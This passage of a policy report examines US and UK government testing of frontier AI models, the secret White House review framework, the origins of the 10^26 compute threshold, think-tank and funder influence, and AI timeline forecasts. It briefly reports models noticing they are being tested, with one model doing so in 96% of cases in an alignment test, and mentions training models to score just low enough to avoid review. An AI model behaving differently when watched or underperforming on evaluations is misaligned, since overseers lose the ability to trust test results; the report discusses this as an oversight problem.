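Testers can do less when a developer has not set up access for them. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a few days after its release. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while other models' scores drew on many more.

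By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not name the models or say how many evaluations covered each subject, so the figure shows how much testing CAISI did, not what it found. The mandate gives priority to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons, but the published evaluations cover a wider range of subjects. In November 2025, for instance, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics.

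Recent models also often express suspicion that they are being tested, which weakens the results as evidence of how they behave at other times. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test.

### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.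 A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

Members of both parties treated the story as credible. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked Lutnick why CAISI had been unable to publish its assessments. Neither letter independently confirms the instruction, because Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) and Khanna's letter both cite the Journal's story in a footnote. Better support came in November, when the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*,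 2026).

CAISI and the UK institute still published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, so the halt was not complete. They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In the simulated network attack that the UK institute had also used to test Mythos, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It never achieved the most serious kind of software attack in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 of 41 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

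This exception suggests that officials were more willing to publish results about a Chinese model than about American ones. The British partner may also have influenced the decision to publish, since it continued to publish its own findings. But the administration did not publish everything about Chinese models either. Its AI Action Plan had told CAISI to test them for Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included this information.

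CAISI was also in a weak position to resist. Its first director of 2026, Collin Burns, lasted four days, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let the White House alter or suppress findings to suit technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money.

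In July, UK AISI published a report on AI trends that included results for two Chinese models and described how the institute tests models on both narrow hacking skills and longer attacks on simulated networks. American legislators who wanted a government assessment of Mythos could read one from the British government.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 also told officials to write a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, and they finished it by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that White House staff went through the final version on 4 August with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

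Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details of the framework only with participating companies, leaving out other developers, policymakers, researchers and American allies. The order does not require officials to publish the framework.

Some of the contents leaked on the day of the meeting. People briefed on the framework told reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that:

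- it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", but does not clearly define either term;
- it excludes open models, which anyone can download and run;
- during the 30-day review, the government must store models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs;
- officials from several agencies take part in the review.

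Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better picture of what the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the government finds.

If the leaks are accurate, the framework would not cover models like Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to make freely downloadable. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The framework's vague definitions also give officials a lot of discretion. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

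Pressure to publish the framework had achieved little by November. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026) qualified his headline, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, with the words "Very partly". Democrats were still demanding answers in October, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy.

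### Is the secrecy justified?

Attackers could learn from a detailed public report which model to use and which methods work. Publishing a benchmark's questions also lets developers train a model to score well on them, or just low enough to avoid review, which makes the benchmark less useful. According to Gizmodo, the instruction to CAISI came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Budd wanted CAISI to publish but agreed that the National Security Agency (NSA) should help assess the models and that the danger of adversaries stealing American technology was real.

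These are good reasons to protect test questions and attack methods, but weaker reasons to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for choosing partners. The Kimi K3 report shows that an institute can publish scores and a general description of its tests without giving attackers instructions.

When CAISI keeps its results private, lawmakers also become more dependent on what companies tell them. To learn what a new American model can do, they have to rely mainly on the developer's system card, blog posts and testimony, plus whatever the UK institute or private testers publish. Developers choose most of the tests behind those accounts. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, but they cannot quote them in public debate. State legislators, who have passed the main American laws on frontier models, do not normally receive such briefings.

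### Assessors inside the companies

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside researchers more access to their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of the nonprofit METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

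OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

These assessors may see things that a government tester with 30 days and a finished model would miss, such as how a company responds to a warning from its own staff. Their reports could also give lawmakers public evidence that does not come from the developer's own employees. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and answer to the government, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The value of the arrangement will depend on how much the companies redact and whether they continue it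 after a damaging report.

### The International AI Safety Report

Policymakers who cannot see the results of government tests can still read the *International AI Safety Report*, which brings together research from around the world. The British government commissioned it after the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK institute provides its secretariat. Experts nominated by about 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD advise Bengio's writing team. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

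Each edition reviews existing research and does not recommend particular policies. For each risk, it describes what researchers have found, what they don't yet know and where experts disagree. For example, the first edition reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not cause loss of control, but experts rated that outcome anywhere from implausible to likely over the next several years. This shows readers that the evidence is unsettled, which a single study or a company's warning might not reveal.

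Of the texts compared earlier, only the California Report and the Assembly committee's hearing paper cite this synthesis, so it influenced SB 53 indirectly at most. The EU's AI Act predates the first full edition and so could not cite it.

Bengio was one of the California Report's outside reviewers, so the report is not fully independent of the synthesis. The synthesis depends heavily on published research, so if CAISI finds something important about a new model and cannot publish it, the next edition will probably leave it out, and so will the policy documents that rely on that edition.

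### Two proposals to change the order

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed two ways to make the system set up by Executive Order 14409 more trustworthy. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it mainly objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. The Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency also help develop the benchmark and set the threshold, according to Budd's letter.

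The first proposal would have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

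The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the experts who check the NSA's work. The assessments would therefore be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The assessors would also work on a classified process, so lawmakers and the public might learn no more than they do now.

The second proposal would make more information public. NIST would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Companies could see whether they qualified for early access to a powerful model, and outsiders could question a choice of partner that did not fit the criteria. The criteria would not reveal how any model had performed, so the government could publish them and still argue that test results should stay secret for security reasons.

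## What do think tanks, academics and their funders contribute?

The Federation of American Scientists is one of many outside groups that write policy proposals for officials. Several groups often propose the same thing, so it is hard to tell whose version officials used. The compute threshold is easier to trace because it is a specific number. A think tank proposed a threshold of 10^26 training operations to Congress in June 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order four months later, and state legislators have used it since.

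### What the threshold counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

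*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations first appears in testimony from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In March 2023, its president, Jason Matheny, suggested in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* that the government track powerful AI hardware, but he gave no threshold. In April, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) proposed using the Defense Production Act, which gives the US president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report training runs above 10^27 "bit operations". In June, *Advancing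 Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* proposed 10^26 operations.

He may have changed the unit more than the threshold. If each operation uses 16-bit numbers, as is common in AI training, 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 operations.

Matheny gave no reason for either number. That September, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, did give one, describing 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before" in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). The threshold was therefore based on the size of existing models, with no evidence that a model becomes dangerous at that size.

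Academics contributed more to the idea of a compute threshold than to the specific number. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), written by a group that included academics and AI company staff, used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have dangerous abilities. The term is now in the title of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the 2023 paper as one source of the idea that governments should give extra scrutiny to models above a certain level of compute.

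Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Like Matheny's April proposal, it relied on the Defense Production Act. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives no reason for either number. Both were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria.

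The number has outlived the order, and SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use it.

| Text | Threshold | Reason or source for the number | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, June 2023 | 10^26 | None given | Not addressed |
| Alstott, September 2023 | 10^26 | Several times larger than any earlier system | Not addressed |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None given | Commerce Department sets and updates it |
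| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The state of the art | European Commission can amend it |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 and training cost above $100 million | Executive Order 14110, according to CSIS | A state body could have updated it from 2027 |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, with revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Executive Order 14110, according to CSIS | Legislature can amend it after yearly state advice |

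The American threshold of 10^26 operations was meant for future models, while the European threshold of 10^25 also covered some existing ones. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold, but GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had probably passed the European one. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the thresholds amounts to about 20 months of growth. The gap reflects a choice about when to start regulating at least as much as a disagreement about which models are dangerous.

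The European threshold is also easier to override. A developer whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can use other criteria, such as the number of users, to classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Most academic defences of these thresholds came after officials had adopted them. Heim and Koessler published theirs seven months after Biden signed the order, and described the existing literature as "relatively scarce". By July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* called 10^26 a standard, and the threshold's wide use made it look better supported than it was.

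### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the company's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold exempts most small companies. But Heim and Koessler call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". They recommend using it as a first filter, then testing the model to decide which safeguards it needs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage approach.

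Critics doubt that compute works even as a filter. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26-operation threshold arbitrary and argues that more efficient training undermines it by letting developers get more from the same amount of compute. It also notes that most developers of well-known commercial models do not disclose how much compute they used. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

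Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and that regulators can update the threshold. This works only if regulators do update it, and they may not know whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, since smaller training runs can then produce dangerous models. But regulators have a reason to raise it if models above it turn out to be safe, or if many small companies begin to cross it.

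The number of models above the threshold is likely to grow quickly. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above 10^26 operations. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number at two, with about 30 above 10^25. It forecast 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% range: 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306). Alstott had proposed the threshold for models larger than any before them, but by the end of 2028 many of the models above it would be well behind the frontier.

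Researchers and lawmakers also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after its main run, because it usually added only about 1% to the total and at most about 14%. California counts both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). California's choice looks better than it would have in 2024, because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

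California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Legislators would have to change the law to adopt its recommendations. They acknowledged the threshold's main weakness in the findings of SB 53, where they warned that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may be needed.

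Legislators have added tests based on training cost and revenue, but these mostly show whether a developer can afford to comply. The cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is closer to the danger the order addresses, but officials can run it only once a model exists. A compute threshold can alert them before training starts.

### RAND's part in the Biden order

RAND helped write Executive Order 14110, though accounts differ on how much. In December 2023 Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the compute threshold. Republican senator Ted Cruz cited the story in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

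RAND said it contributed initial recommendations for some provisions, and later said that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND's job was to conduct and share research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

RAND influenced the order, although the order does not cite it. The dates and the threshold match, and RAND acknowledges making recommendations and had little reason to exaggerate its role once the order became controversial. Cruz, an opponent of the order, wrote that it "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony, but a comparison of five of them with the order shows that the White House weakened several.

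| Alstott's recommendation | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Operators report computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips | They report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 320,000 A100 chips |
| Operators check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Commerce proposes identity checks and reports for foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep them secure | Developers report the security measures they take |
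| Independent experts assess these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report the results of their own safety tests |
| Suppliers of synthetic genes check customers and screen orders | Researchers with federal funding must buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework |

The White House took up most of these subjects but left out the power to hold back a model. It also set a much higher threshold for computing clusters, which suggests that officials took other advice or made their own calculations.

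RAND staff also approached Congress privately. In April 2023 Alstott sent contacts a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said this was because the proposal was not final. Politico reported the exchange in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023).

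Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing proposal followed that September, but they could have taken the idea from Altman, who had publicly called for it. The clearest sign that RAND affected a legislator is a remark by Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND had evidently made him more worried, but the remark does not connect its testimony to any particular rule.

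### Open Philanthropy's grants and fellowships

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, helped fund much of RAND's AI work. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity research in May. Its records list another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. It later gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and, in May 2025, $2.5 million for several programmes. Matheny could decide how to spend each grant.

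Hiday told Politico that RAND has strict rules against funders influencing its findings and that the grants did not affect its recommendations. The dates partly support him, because Matheny had urged Congress in March 2023, the month before the first of these grants, to consider tracking AI hardware.

But a funder can affect policy without changing anyone's mind. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, explains the April grant by saying Open Philanthropy was impressed with Matheny's earlier work on technology and security. A foundation that funds people who already share its concerns gives them more staff and time to make their case. Researchers with other priorities may not have a comparable donor.

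Some of the money went towards placing people in government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. By October 2023 there were more than a dozen AI fellows, according to Politico. Three senators who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. One fellow in Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

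A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Other critics feared the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from problems such as bias and copyright.

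Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", but also said it valued "ideological diversity". Heinrich's office said that its fellow worked under senior staff and that the senator made the decisions. Blumenthal's office also said that the senator acted independently, but would not say whether its fellow was working on his licensing plan.

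These replies leave the fellows' effect on legislation unclear. A fellow might draft a clause or explain a technical term to a senator who had already decided what to do. Zwetsloot said Congress needed more in-house experts so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and that he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, have also helped fund congressional staff who work on AI.

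The critics' financial argument is weaker than their argument about whose concerns get heard. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that rules for frontier models would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would help smaller ones. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, answered that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. That may be true, but Congress never passed one, and SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties. Moskovitz also promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, which had reportedly grown to about $500 million, to his charity.

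A similar dispute concerns the White House. In 2021 Matheny, then a Biden adviser, recruited Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the center, and Open Philanthropy funded it almost entirely. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

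Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. Anthropic's support came after the limits existed, so it does not show that the company or its investors prompted them. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

In September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order, Matheny also joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". That answers the charge that he would profit personally, but he still had a responsibility to a company the order would affect.

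### Groups that oppose state regulation

The organisations that want fewer AI rules have at least as much money as those that want more, and in Trump's second term they have had better access to the White House. By 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch were backing a loose campaign against strict rules for advanced models. Ted Lieu had said in 2023 that such models "freaked" him out, but by 2024 he was telling reporters that he would need to know the specific threat before legislating. Two years later he co-sponsored the "kill switch" bill.

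Leading the Future, a network of political action committees and nonprofits, launched in August 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. It began with more than $100 million, including $25 million each from some donors, and aims to defeat candidates who support the strictest AI rules, according to a Politico profile reproduced in *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations* (2026).

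A second group, Innovation Council Action, appeared in March 2026. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reported that the group's leader, former White House aide Taylor Budowich, promised to support policymakers who "stand with the president". Sacks endorsed the group soon after leaving his White House post.

Their main arguments are that regulation slows innovation, that different laws in each state make compliance harder, and that China could overtake the United States as a result. All three have reached official policy:

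- In January 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14179 told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.
- In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds.
- In December another order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on funding for states with "onerous AI laws", as CSIS describes.
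- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state laws.

The administration kept using the argument about innovation even in its response to Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that, on the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House said oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Neither campaign group existed when the January order and the Action Plan were issued, so neither group can have caused them. Personal access is a better explanation. Sacks was Trump's AI adviser throughout 2025, and the December order gave him a joint role in preparing the recommendations to Congress. Dean Ball, who wrote the *Framework* that argued against a central AI regulator, worked in the White House that year and helped draft the Action Plan.

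In both Ball's case and RAND's, a policy researcher published proposals and then helped write an official text. The public can judge the *Framework* and RAND's testimony, but it has no record of what their authors argued in private. Trump disliked regulation before he hired either man, so they may have influenced how he deregulated more than his decision to do so.

The claim that state laws slow innovation needs evidence too. Researchers could, for example, measure what developers spend on complying with each law, or check whether companies delay releasing models in states with stricter rules. The amount of money spent promoting the claim is not evidence of whether it is true, and neither is the amount spent promoting warnings about catastrophic risk.

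### Experts who change employers

People also carry ideas between research, government and industry when they change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November on how California should carry out SB 53, lists its contributors' new employers in footnotes:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, now works at Anthropic.
- Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, now works at OpenAI.
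- Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins now work at Coefficient Giving.
- Michael Chen now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI incidents under SB 53.

These moves can help both government and industry. Chen knows the arguments about which incidents companies should report, and his new agency has to handle those reports. Cuéllar can explain to Anthropic what SB 53 was meant to achieve.

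The same moves can create conflicts of interest. Someone who hopes to work for an AI company may hesitate, perhaps without noticing, to recommend a rule the company would dislike. Someone who has left for a company may use contacts in government to help it. A regulator who came from an AI company may find it hard to judge former colleagues' work critically.

The Carnegie report's recommendations show no obvious bias towards companies. They call for California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that companies tell the government enough about serious incidents. The footnotes disclose the possible conflicts of interest, but not when each person began discussing their new job, which matters most for judging whether the job could have affected the advice.

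Shared authorship is a more definite limitation. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar worked on both. They know the law's reasoning unusually well, but they are assessing an approach they recommended, so their support should not count as a second, independent opinion.

### Do the two parties cite the same research?

Politicians and think tanks on the left and right often use different studies, even when working on the same issue. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees, classified by the party in control, and 191,118 from 121 left- or right-leaning think tanks. Only 5% to 6% of the scientific papers cited were cited by both sides.

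Some of that gap is unavoidable, because most papers receive very few policy citations and both parties cannot cite a paper that is cited only once. To account for this, Furnas and colleagues randomly shuffled the citations while keeping each party's total and each paper's total the same. In the shuffled data, both parties cited about 12% to 13% of papers, more than twice the real share.

The gap remained among papers with at least two citations. In Congress, both parties cited 31.1% of these papers, compared with an expected 58.7%. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%.

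Differences in the subjects each party worked on explained only part of this. In one pair of think-tank reports on the minimum wage, the left-leaning report cited research on how the gains were distributed, while the right-leaning one cited research almost entirely on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both reports. Both might have described their sources accurately, but someone who read only one would have missed much of the relevant evidence.

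The parties also differed in how often they cited research. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper as those from Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite one as right-leaning think tanks. These figures don't show which side used research better, because a document can cite many studies and still leave out the ones that contradict it.

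The results may not apply to frontier AI. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the state laws, and the sample leaves out think tanks without a clear ideology. Frontier AI also divides people within each party, as Hawley's bills with Democrats show. On this issue, a lawmaker's choice of advisers may be a better guide than party membership to which studies the lawmaker will see.

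## Do surveys and forecasts set the timelines that policy assumes?

A lawmaker's choice of advisers matters especially for timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. In spring 2026, the median expert on a larger panel had expected AI to outperform most professionals around 2050. The forecasts refer to different milestones, but a legislator relying on the first would expect to have much less time to prepare than one relying on the second.

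Official texts rarely cite surveys or forecasts of AI timelines. The dates officials have heard have often come from company executives or other witnesses. The deadlines in the rules seem to follow ordinary legislative practice more than any forecast.

### Surveys and a one-sentence statement

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, emailed people who had published at leading AI conferences and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

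Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Others answered a similar question about every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach even odds until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should have been close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. The median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

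The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Researchers who think a lot about the future of AI may have been more likely to reply, but that group includes both the most worried and the most enthusiastic, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which showed that prominent people took the risk seriously, but the statement didn't measure what share of researchers agreed.

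### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The panel behind the 2050 figure includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). The institute also surveys the public. Its latest published results on human-level AI come from April and May 2026. 264 experts and superforecasters took part in both that wave and the first one in 2025.

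The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

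Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it happened at all. They did not directly forecast when the system would exist. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

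The 2050 figure therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers the probability of agreement by 2050 to roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, although medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. That puts the typical expert's even-odds date some years after 2050.

Asking people to predict a panel's verdict has caused confusion before. In an earlier question, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists how many of their colleagues would choose each one as the best match. The institute at first presented the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

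The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts still fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

### How long a task can AI finish?

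Many of the shorter timelines draw on measurements by METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. In simplified form, the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because p equals one half when t equals h. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

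METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model works alone for two hours.

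Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. The article cites The Information's account of METR's latest update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

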